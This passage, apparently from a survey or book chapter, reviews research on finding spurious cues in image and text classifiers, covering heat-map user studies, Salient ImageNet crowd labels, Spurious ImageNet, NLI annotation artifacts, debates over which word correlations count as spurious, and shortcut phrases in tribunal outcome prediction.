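| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

Occlusion covers one patch of the picture at a time and records the effect on the output, while Grad-CAM draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network. These two methods and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation, but three others, including Integrated Gradients, were not. The unrelated map did not help, so the improvement didn't come just from having something extra to look at.

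Nobody had told the participants about the background, so the cue was unknown to them. Both studies included SmoothGrad, so the choice of method can't fully explain the different results. The tasks differed in several other ways.

The participants in the wolf study knew there was something to find. According to the appendix of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a practice session taught them to infer a model's rule from heat maps, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed it. The researchers also told participants that the AI made mistakes and asked them to work out what its answers depended on. The blinded participants in the dog study had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong.

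Participants also saw many mistakes, because Colin and colleagues chose pictures so that the network was wrong half the time. Someone who always named the correct animal would therefore score 50%. A husky in snow labelled "wolf" helps show whether the network relies on the animal or the background, which a correctly labelled wolf in snow does not. Seeing these mistakes was not enough by itself, as the group without heat maps reached only 63% in the last session. But the mistakes gave the other groups examples on which to test their ideas.

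The cue was also easier to see. Every photograph has a background, so every heat map could show it, whereas a tag that marks one breed out of ten is missing from most pictures. In addition, there were only two possible answers to compare.

Finally, the two studies define success differently. Predicting 78% of a network's answers shows that a person has learned something about its rule, but not that they would refuse to use the network. A participant could predict "wolf" from snow without considering whether snow is a legitimate clue. In the dog study, blinded SmoothGrad users did trust the model less than the control group did, so the two studies would look much closer if Adebayo and colleagues had counted any such loss of trust as success. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is uncertain. Based on the two designs, I think the instruction to look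 for a rule and the supply of mistakes mattered most, since both turn an open-ended inspection into a puzzle with feedback.

The benefit disappeared on a harder task. Colin and colleagues asked another 241 people to predict how a standard image network would label red foxes and kit foxes, and none of the six methods improved predictions compared with having no explanation. The researchers suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image a network responds to, but not which property of that part. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. A blurred background would raise the same problem, because a map that highlights the background doesn't show whether the network is responding to the blur or the scenery.

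### How expectations affect the result

People also tend to judge an explanation by whether it fits what they already believe instead of by its logic, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, people reject the valid argument "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" more often than the same argument about cats.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested the effect with two networks that answer questions about a short passage. One was good at the task, and the other had been trained to find the last word of the question and answer with its first appearance in the passage. Participants guessed each network's answer and then saw what it was. Without explanations, they predicted the second network's answer only 16% of the time, and 48% of the time they guessed the correct answer to the question. Participants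 kept expecting sensible answers even after repeated feedback.

For the strange network, highlighting the ten most important words raised people's success rate to 69% with plain gradients and 58% with Integrated Gradients. Some of this gain may not reflect understanding of the rule, because the highlights stayed visible while people guessed and could point to the answer. For the good network, Integrated Gradients did better, at 84% compared with 79% for plain gradients. Testing only good networks would therefore have favored Integrated Gradients, even though it was worse at revealing a strange one.

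In a second experiment, participants compared explanations from two networks and tried to pick the better network. With Integrated Gradients, they were right 95% of the time when the worse network was the silly one. They were right only 52% of the time when it was a mediocre network that behaved more sensibly, even though that network still scored about 20 points lower than the better one. With plain gradients, they were right 85% of the time when the worse network was the mediocre one.

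This matters for unknown cues because a shortcut is easiest to catch when its explanation looks absurd. A heat map that highlights a hospital tag looks wrong because people don't expect a medical model to rely on one. But if the image shows a hand with no tag, the heat map may look reasonable whichever model produced it.

### Better tests for a named suspect

Once someone has named a cue, there are now more reliable ways to test for it than the ones Adebayo and colleagues used. In August 2026, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, introduced a method that addresses a weakness of concept scores. A concept may be easy to detect in a network's activations simply because it is correlated with the label in the images used for the audit. ICON instead divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the listed concepts, the label and a remainder:

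shares of the listed concepts + share of the label + unexplained share = 1

It first finds combinations of concepts that vary most closely with the activations. Within each combination, it credits the strongest variable first, then credits each later variable only for what that variable adds. A concept that merely accompanies the label should therefore receive almost no credit.

Rane and colleagues tested this by inserting an artefact that looks like the edge of a microscope lens into skin-cancer images. They trained ten networks, with the artefact on between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. Across these networks, the artefact's share of the importance assigned to the listed concepts and classes at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. Comparing each network's accuracy with and without the artefact confirmed that the networks trained with more of it relied on it more.

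As a control, the researchers audited the network that had never seen the artefact, using images in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a simpler test, which tries to predict the concept from the activations, gave it up to 12%. In a similar check with a timestamp that appeared in no training set, TCAV's figure ranged from 0.5% to 11%. TCAV was the method that led informed participants to reject the spurious dog classifier, so the same kind of score could also make people suspect a sound model.

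ICON can also test cues that nobody planted. A network that picked out binge drinkers from brain scans was right 60.0% of the time, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the person's sex, though sex was already on the researchers' list of 30 concepts. When they retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON cannot discover a concept outside the list. The unexplained share only hints that one may be missing. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, about 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained, which could mean that a concept was missing or that the network encoded a listed one in a way that a linear method can't capture. A low unexplained share doesn't prove that a network is safe either. If an auditor left the microscope artefact off the list and it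 was strongly correlated with melanoma, ICON could attribute much of the artefact's effect to the melanoma label, making the shortcut look like medical knowledge.

Some methods try to produce the list automatically. Adebayo and colleagues tested one that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A more recent attempt, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), extracts concepts from inside an image network and flags those that the network relies on for a class but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data. This method doesn't need a human inspector, but it does need data in which the cue rarely accompanies the class, and it is hard to be sure of that for a cue nobody has thought of.

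*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that generates altered images that change the classifier's answer and asks a teacher for feedback on them. The method outperformed other correction methods on five datasets without anyone naming the cue in advance. The teacher still has to recognise that the altered feature is irrelevant to the task, which is much easier for a hospital tag than for a change too subtle to see.

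## Crowd workers judge the features of ImageNet classifiers

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used a neural network to pick out candidate features and paid crowd workers to judge them. They divided the work this way because almost anyone can tell that a bird feeder is not part of a hummingbird, but only once something has drawn their attention to the feeder. The images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which is too large for anyone to search for such cues by hand.

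### Choosing five features per class

The features came from an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on images altered slightly to fool it. Such networks resist small changes to an image but are less accurate than ordinary ones. Singla and Feizi used one because its internal units tend to respond to things people can recognise, such as water or wires.

The layer just before the output has 2,048 of these units. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of their activations, so each unit's average contribution is easy to calculate:

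importance of a unit for a class = its average activation on images the network assigns to that class × its weight in the class's score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit for water has an average activation of 3 on images classified as "drake" (a male duck) and a weight of 0.2, so it adds 0.6 to the score. A unit for beaks with an average activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5 adds only 0.5, so the water matters more. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important units for each class. An earlier method picked units that predicted a network's mistakes, but this overlooks cues that lead to right answers, such as a hospital tag when the model is used at that hospital.

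For each pair of a class and a unit, workers saw the five images that activated the unit most, with heat maps of where it responded. They also saw altered copies that exaggerated whatever the unit responded to. These helped when a heat map covered two things, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it. The altered copy had more wires, which showed that the unit responded to the wires. Workers were also given the name and definition of the class and three example photographs. They then chose whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and explained their answer. Five workers judged each pair and earned ten cents each. The feature counted as spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background", and as core otherwise.

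Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers called a dog's limbs spurious, which was reasonable under that definition because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog. In the final version of the question, Singla and Feizi asked only what belongs to the object.

### What the workers decided

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to the rest of ImageNet, and *Spuriosity Rankings* built on the combined results.

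| Round | Classes | Pairs judged | Called spurious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 232 | 1,160 | 160 | 13.8% |
| Extension | 768 | 3,840 | 468 | 12.2% |

Both later papers give the total as 630, although the two rounds add up to 628. The spurious features were spread over 357 classes. All five features were spurious in 15 classes, including "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

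Some of these verdicts were close. One unit for the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat, received three votes for spurious and two for core. The two workers who voted for core wrote that the red area was on the animal, while the other three placed it on the mountain or in the background. They disagreed about what the heat map highlighted, but probably agreed that a mountain would be a spurious feature. For the class "groom", four units responded to nearly the same pictures, yet the workers called three of them spurious and one core.

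Singla and Feizi then applied each verdict to many more images without asking anyone to judge each one. They ranked the training images of a class by the unit's activation and took the top 65, about 5% of the class. As a check, workers compared the heat maps of the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked images in that set. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heat maps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

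The extension raised the number to 260 images per pair and tested 15 of them. The overall pass rate was again about 95%, but it was 96.5% for core features and only 86.8% for spurious ones, so about one spurious label in eight did not carry over reliably. The check shows only that the heat maps keep highlighting the same thing, so if the original vote was wrong, all 260 images get the wrong label.

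### Whether classifiers use these features

A worker who answers "background" is judging whether the feature is legitimate, and even that judgement is incomplete. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick whose flame is so bright that it hides the stick. The flame is not part of the matchstick, but it is good evidence that one is there.

The importance score gives some evidence that the network relies on a feature, because it measures how much a unit adds to the class score. But it applies only to the adversarially trained network, which few people would deploy. To test ordinary networks, Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions, mild enough to leave the content recognisable, and measured how much accuracy fell.

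The clearest case was the drake class, where ResNet-50, an ordinary network, was right on 95.4% of the clean images. Noise on any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature in the first round, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

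Workers also judged some other features spurious that ResNet-50 did not appear to rely on much. The most important unit for "bullet train" responded to something workers said was not part of the train, but adding noise to that area lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.5 points. Either the ordinary network made little use of the cue or the noise was too weak to hide it.

The same research group later described other weaknesses of the noise test. Noisy images are unlike those the networks normally process, and some networks tolerate noise better than others. The highlighted regions also overlap, so noise meant for the background may cover part of the object. Overlap is a less likely explanation for the drake result, because noise aimed at parts of the bird had so little effect.

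*Spuriosity Rankings* replaced the noise with ordinary photographs. For each class, the researchers ranked the validation images by how strongly they activated the spurious units, then compared accuracy on the top ten and bottom ten images. For the class "otter", the top images prominently show water, while the bottom ones show otters on land. All 89 models they tested were less accurate without the cues, by 10 to 30 points when averaged over the classes.

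This comparison is more realistic, but it isn't an intervention test, because an otter on land may also be farther away or in a less common pose. Accuracy was sometimes lower when the cue was present. For the class "car wheel", average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on images that prominently showed the body of a car than on those that didn't. ImageNet has separate classes for kinds of car, so a network that answers with one of those may be describing the image well. Accuracy was lower with the cue in 15.7% of the classes. In the five most extreme, 80% of the images with the strongest cues contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore problems with the labels.

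### Photographs of the cue without the object

A more direct test is to show a classifier the bird feeder without the hummingbird. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) built a test set of this kind in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They were looking for spurious features that can trigger a class by themselves, which they call harmful. Under this definition, a classifier may use a feeder to become more confident about a hummingbird it also detects, but it should not predict "hummingbird" from a feeder alone.

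They also began with an adversarially trained network but examined combinations of units instead of single ones. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most among the training images of a class. For each of the leading 128, they started from a plain grey picture and adjusted its pixels to increase that combination's contribution to the class score. They kept the ten combinations whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. If one of these pictures shows a feeder with no bird and the network still classifies it as "hummingbird", the feeder alone may be enough to produce that label.

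A machine learning researcher reviewed the ten combinations for every class and marked 337 as spurious. The review took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337, and the two dropped any they disagreed about, leaving 322 in 233 classes. This is only about 3% of all the combinations, partly because their definition of spurious was stricter than the crowd workers'.

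The team then chose 100 of these features and collected 75 photographs for each from a separate set of nine million. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the cue and not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, includes photographs of graffiti without freight cars, flags without flagpoles and handwriting without quills.

Neuhaus and colleagues scored each classifier by AUC. Here, AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability for a class to a real image of that class than to a photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that did not use the cues should score close to 1.

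| Classifier | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger version, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | Larger version, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, which may be why training on it helped. But a classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors. The second ConvNeXt-L in the table scored 0.93 for "quill" but assigned more than 70% of the handwriting photographs to that class. For "puck" it scored 0.69 and was wrong on every photograph. Pucks are tiny or invisible in many of the hockey pictures, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned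 what a puck looks like.

The team kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already got wrong, so these error rates do not apply to graffiti or handwriting in general. In a smaller check that avoided this selection, the researchers gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, Venetian-style canals and American flags without consulting any model. The adversarially trained network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canals "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". It made 21 errors in 30 photographs, but the check covered only three cues and used the weakest classifier in the table.

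In the same check, the researchers also changed the network to cancel whatever the spurious combinations added to the class score, and the errors fell from 21 to 7. This links the errors to the features that people had marked. The photographs alone could not establish that link, because a picture of a feeder may also contain red flowers or something else the network associates with hummingbirds. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 points after the change.

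### What the method adds

Neither group began with a list of suspected cues. Unlike the blinded participants in the dog-breed experiment, the ImageNet workers were shown a feature that a calculation had already singled out and asked a question that takes less than a minute to answer. With this help, people identified hundreds of unlisted cues, many of which also affected networks that weren't used in the search. In September 2026, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* reported that its automatic method had picked out two of the same cues as Neuhaus and colleagues in an ordinary image network, graffiti for freight cars and feeders for hummingbirds.

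The approach also works on image collections that nobody designed to contain shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* refitted only the last layer of the adversarially trained network to a collection of faces. The researchers soon found that pink counted towards "female" and a suit and tie towards "male".

### Cues that the workers never judged

The two ImageNet projects give some indication of how much the method misses, though this is harder to establish. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the crowd study had found no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. One of these classes is "freight car", although the workers' instructions used graffiti on a freight car as an example of something that is not part of the object.

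One reason is the limit of five units. In the first round, spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the first three, so there are probably more below fifth place. The five units can also be redundant. For "badger", three of them had the same five top images, which left less room for other features. The combinations that Neuhaus and colleagues used overlap much less.

Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach might also miss reliance on attributes such as gender or race, which have no specific location for a heat map to outline. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports a partial exception, in which a unit used to classify hair colour responded to faces. The faces that activated it most appeared to share one skin colour, and those that activated it least appeared to share another, so the researchers suspected a racial cue. They noticed this by comparing the two groups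 of images, whereas the crowd workers who judged the ImageNet features saw only the images with the highest activations.

Workers may accept a spurious cue as legitimate if they cannot name or see it. As with the fox pictures, a heat map doesn't show which property of the highlighted area matters. If a unit responded to traces of image compression on a dog's fur, the heat map would highlight the dog and workers would correctly answer "main object". A "core" verdict is therefore weaker evidence than a "spurious" one.

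Finally, the workers would never see a cue that only ordinary networks use, because an adversarially trained network proposes all the candidates. *Spuriosity Rankings* argues that such cues are mostly meaningless patterns, which an audit should ignore. This argument is unconvincing if the audit is meant to predict failures, since a classifier can depend on a pattern that means nothing to people.

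The paper's other defence is that models tend to share their weaknesses. The gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between models, and the paper concludes from this that training data matters far more than training method. But the correlation covers only cues already drawn from the one network. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that two models of similar accuracy differed substantially. One relied more on low-level cues spread across the whole image, and the other relied more on finer but still irrelevant details.

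Newer methods do without crowd workers, partly to cover more classes. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4 to suggest objects and backgrounds that often accompany each class, then used an object detector to sort photographs by whether they contained each suggestion. It tested models that answer questions about images, using the same 100 classes as Spurious ImageNet. For each class, the researchers chose the cue that made the largest difference to how often the model recognised the object, so the results describe the worst cases they found. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, recognised the object in 97.0% of photographs with the chosen cue and 83.3% of those without it. The method discards suggestions that are hard for the detector to find, such as sunlight, and a language model can only suggest cues that have names.

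Nobody has a complete list of ImageNet's shortcuts, so we don't know what share of them any of these methods misses. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides 130 models built to rely on particular visual attributes, with 18 types of reliance in all. Researchers can use these models to count what a method misses, but only for cues that the designers thought to plant.

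## Which words count as spurious in text classifiers

Words are easier to inspect than image patches because anyone can read them and count how often each appears with each label. In 2018, two research groups used such counts to find shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of judging whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first.

To build SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers read photograph captions and wrote three sentences for each: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In principle, nobody should be able to tell which is which without the caption. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone, and it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving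 the most common answer. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried the same thing on ten collections and beat the most common answer on six.

The clues came from the workers' habits. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. "Sleeping" also became a sign because it contradicts almost any activity, as did "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have made this worse. Their example paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became signs that a sentence was true.

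To see whether full models used these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs by whether the caption-blind classifier got them right. The best of three full models was right on 93.4% of the pairs that this classifier solved and 72.7% of the rest. This suggests that the model relied on the same clues, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy pairs to fix this could create new clues. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in the other two classes and become a clue for those.

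### Whether every correlation is spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a much stricter standard in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. Even the correlation between "amazing" and positive film reviews counts. The word is more common in praise, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader reads the rest before deciding.

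They also show why large collections will almost always fail this standard. Suppose that half of all possible reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever a writer thinks of a negative one, there is a probability *r* that the writer discards it and tries again. Out of 100 such ideas, all 50 positive ones survive, along with 50 × (1 − *r*) negative ones, so the share of positive reviews becomes:

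share positive = 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Whether anyone can detect this small bias depends on *n*, the number of times the word appears:

*z* = (share positive − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25 ÷ *n*)

The same writer's habit gives a *z* of about 0.5 with 100 appearances, which could easily be luck, and about 5.3 with 10,000. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at once, so *z* has to reach roughly 5 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The habit is therefore detectable only in the larger collection.

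The test flagged far more words than earlier searches had. Two of the strongest signs of a sentence that might be true were "for" and "to", which few people would have suspected. Workers may have used these words to add a purpose to the caption, as the instructions did with "to catch a stick".

These weaker associations seem to affect models too. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a network trained on SNLI. For each label, the 50 words most strongly associated with it raised the network's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 least associated words did. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a network may treat a word differently in a real sentence.

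One objection is that balancing single words does not go far enough. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard. A model can still memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove that shortcut but leave nothing to learn from these phrases. In general, if researchers balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text, no information about the label remains.

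Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether a model should lose all of these correlations. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information is right to assume so. A model without this assumption would avoid some mistakes about unwanted gifts, but it would understand ordinary sentences less well.

### Pizza, negation and a toy grammar

Eisenstein instead objects that the standard treats words with very different roles alike. In the toy grammar that generates his restaurant reviews, one setting controls how often praise goes to pizza instead of sushi, and two more control how often positive and negative reviews use negation.

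In a simplified version with invented numbers, 500 of 1,000 reviews are positive, as are 80% of the pizza reviews. Of the positive reviews, 450 use "is delicious" and 50 use "isn't disappointing". Of the negative reviews, 350 use "is disappointing" and 150 use "isn't delicious". "Delicious" therefore appears in 600 reviews, 75% of which are positive. In a second version of the collection, each of the four wordings appears 250 times, so "delicious" and "isn't" no longer predict the verdict.

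| Word | Positive reviews among those with the word, first version | Same, second version | Does swapping the word reverse the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 80% | 80% | No |
| delicious | 75% | 50% | Yes |
| isn't | 25% | 50% | Yes |

In the first version, "pizza" and "delicious" have almost the same association with praise, but a sentiment classifier should ignore only "pizza". If "pizza" were slightly less associated with praise, "delicious" would look like the worse shortcut.

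To meet the standard of Gardner and colleagues, the reviewers would have to like pizza and sushi equally and use negation in exactly half their praise and half their complaints. Eisenstein points out that a larger grammar adds more such conditions, so real text will almost never satisfy them all. He does not dismiss the statistical test, because a harmful cue has to be correlated with the label, but the test also flags many words that a model needs.

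The two sides have partly different goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that a classifier meant only to sort film reviews accurately can usefully rely on the word "amazing". But they want to know whether a machine understands how words combine, so it makes sense for them to remove individual words' power to predict the label on their own. Their standard is much less useful to someone who has a finished classifier and wants to know which of its cues will cause problems.

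### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Eisenstein's analysis leaves negation in an awkward position. Researchers had complained that models used "not" as a shortcut, but "not" also changes what a sentence means. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these two facts with a pair of probabilities borrowed from research on causation:

- **Probability of necessity:** among examples that have the feature and the label, how often the label would change if the feature were different.
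- **Probability of sufficiency:** among examples that have neither, how often adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change whether the review is positive. Negation in language inference has high necessity and low sufficiency. If the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar", then "The man is not playing a guitar" is a contradiction, and removing "not" makes it true. But "The man is famous" might be true or false, and adding "not" doesn't change that.

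Joshi and colleagues estimated a feature's necessity by having a language model replace the feature and then labelling the new examples themselves. They estimated 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for the share of words the two sentences have in common, and 0 for punctuation. These values are rough because they come from only 20 examples, but the gap between punctuation and the other two is large.

In an intervention test, a model has a fault if its answer changes when someone removes an exclamation mark, but it may be interpreting the text correctly if its answer changes when someone removes "not". To test whether the model relies *only* on "not", a tester has to keep that word and change the others, which can introduce new difficulties.

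Joshi and colleagues found this problem when they tested a large version of RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most or all of their words, but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model correctly classified 93.6% of such pairs from MultiNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI, but only 56.2% from HANS, a test set written to expose reliance on shared words. The HANS pairs also require grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", so the lower score may reflect weak grammar as well as this reliance.

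Removing a necessary feature can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers erased information about shared words from the network's activations, its accuracy fell sharply on sentence pairs that shared many words but where the second sentence didn't follow from the first. Erasing information about a planted "!!" had little effect.

Counting can therefore produce a list of candidates, but someone has to decide which are harmful. Joshi and colleagues note that even estimating their two probabilities requires a person to read the altered examples.

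### Two students sort the strongest words

Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, asked two student annotators to sort words from classifiers of IMDB film reviews and Kindle book reviews. The classifiers were logistic regression models, which add up one weight for each word in the review. Adding "Spielberg" shifts the score by exactly that word's weight, so the model's reliance on it is already known. The students only had to judge whether the model should rely on it.

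The students called a word causal if replacing it would be likely to change the verdict, and spurious if it merely accompanied one. "Boring", "wonderful" and "inspiring" were causal, while "movie", "animated" and "definitely" were spurious. Among the words with the largest weights, they labelled 65 causal and 166 spurious for films, and 76 causal and 118 spurious for books. Most of these words were therefore ones the students thought the classifiers should ignore.

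The students gave the same label 96% of the time on average. This is strong agreement, since two people who labelled the film words at random in those proportions would agree only about 60% of the time. But the students first did a round of training to resolve disagreements, so the figure shows how consistently people can apply a shared rule and may overstate how often they would agree without one. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), a forerunner of the study, also reported 96% agreement between two annotators. They disagreed mainly on slang and abbreviations, which one of them may not have known.

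Wang and colleagues then tested whether the labels were useful. They used both ordinary reviews and reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the verdict, for example by changing "interesting" to "boring" and leaving "Spielberg" in place.

| Classifier | Films, ordinary | Films, reversed | Books, ordinary | Books, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 56.7% | 85.3% | 41.2% |
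| Spurious words removed | 83.5% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 51.0% |
| All words not judged causal penalised | 84.3% | 70.0% | 85.5% | 64.1% |

The standard book classifier did worse than guessing on the reversed reviews because the words the editors left unchanged still pointed to the old verdict. Removing the spurious words improved performance on the reversed reviews by 6.6 points for films and 9.8 for books, and lowered it by at most one point on ordinary reviews. The students had evidently found words that misled the classifiers.

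Even so, the book classifier was right on barely half of the reversed reviews after the removal. The approach in the last row worked better. It discouraged large weights during training on every word except those the students had approved. For this version, they searched the whole vocabulary and approved 362 words for films and 293 for books. Penalising only the words marked as spurious in the same search raised accuracy on the reversed reviews to just 63.4% for films and 54.5% for books. A list of legitimate words was more useful than a list of suspicious ones, probably because many slightly misleading words didn't look suspicious enough to list.

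The reversed reviews somewhat favour the students' labels, because an editor reverses a verdict by changing the words that express it, and the students' rule defines those words as causal. The test shows that the labels help against this kind of change, but the changes a classifier encounters in use may be different.

Crowd workers' judgments were less convincing in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. An automatic method proposed 50 shortcut words for each of three collections, and the workers confirmed 32% of the words from film reviews, 56% from restaurant reviews and 100% from reviews of kitchen products. The kitchen words were mostly brands and objects, such as "Pyrex" and "utensils", which are easy to dismiss as spurious. The confirmed film words included "recycled", although calling a plot recycled is usually a criticism. Hiding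 the confirmed words during training changed accuracy on other collections by between −0.2 and +1.4 points, so even correct judgments may make little practical difference.

### Lawyers and the language of tribunal decisions

The task is harder when the rule is difficult to apply. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict whether a claim at the UK Employment Tribunal will win, lose or end in some other way. The models read a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, both of which came from the tribunal's written decision, whose author already knew the result. A phrase such as "claimant failed to" can therefore reveal the outcome, but someone making a forecast before the hearing would not have it.

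The researchers' most interpretable model used 5,000 three-word phrases. They had the language model DeepSeek sort these phrases by whether they revealed a case's outcome explicitly, implicitly or not at all, and it flagged 200. A law professor and a doctoral candidate in law then independently checked 30 phrases, ten from each group, without seeing DeepSeek's answers, the phrases' weights or the outcomes of the cases. When comparing their answers with DeepSeek's, the researchers merged the explicit and implicit groups.

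| Pair of judges | Agreement | Phrases out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and doctoral candidate | 73% | 22 |
| DeepSeek and doctoral candidate | 67% | 20 |
| DeepSeek and professor | 53% | 16 |

Coin tosses would match DeepSeek's sorting on about 15 of the 30 phrases, so the professor's answers give it almost no support. Watson and colleagues argue that the list can tolerate some errors as long as it contains many revealing phrases. That may be true, but this check is weak evidence for it. The sample is also too small to measure agreement precisely. With 22 matches out of 30, the two lawyers' true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 55% to 86%.

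Still, even the top of that range is below the students' 96%, although the lawyers had far more expertise. This is probably because the students could ask whether another word would change the verdict, while the lawyers had to imagine where a phrase came from and whether anyone could have written it before the decision, and three words are often too few to tell. For example, DeepSeek flagged "unauthorised deduction from". The phrase could be part of a finding against an employer, or just the name of a claim about unpaid wages, which would be known from the day the claimant filed it.

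Watson and colleagues measured the effect of the flagged phrases with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the three outcomes equal weight.

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases | 62.27 |
| All phrases in training, flagged ones hidden in the test | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Trained on the flagged phrases alone | 56.07 |

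The 200 phrases are clearly informative, since a model that used nothing else scored 56, while two doctoral students who specialised in employment law scored about 51 from the full summaries. But hiding the phrases from the original model lowered its score by only 1.4 points. This intervention test suggests that the model relied on the phrases to some extent. However, the researchers did not report hiding 200 other phrases for comparison, so part of the drop might come from removing text of any kind.

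Retraining recovered about half of that loss. Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can find genuine legal signals once the shortcuts are gone, but it could also have found other shortcuts. The professor agreed so little with DeepSeek that some revealing phrases probably remained among the 4,800 DeepSeek passed. Annotators who read the full summaries found that about a quarter of the test claims gave away their outcome, and most of the models scored higher on those claims. The exception was a model that used single words, which could not recognise a phrase such as "judgment for claimant". An audit of single words would probably miss such phrases too.

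Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, showed that a model can rely more on one shortcut when training discourages another. They built sentence pairs with two planted cues and trained BERT to tell synonyms from antonyms. Its answers followed the first cue in 90% of the pairs that contained it and the second cue in 75%. The researchers then reduced the weight of training pairs in which the first cue gave away the answer, as someone who knew about only that cue might do. BERT's answers then matched the first cue 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, but matched the second cue 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy on pairs with neither cue barely changed, from 67.6% to 67.1%.

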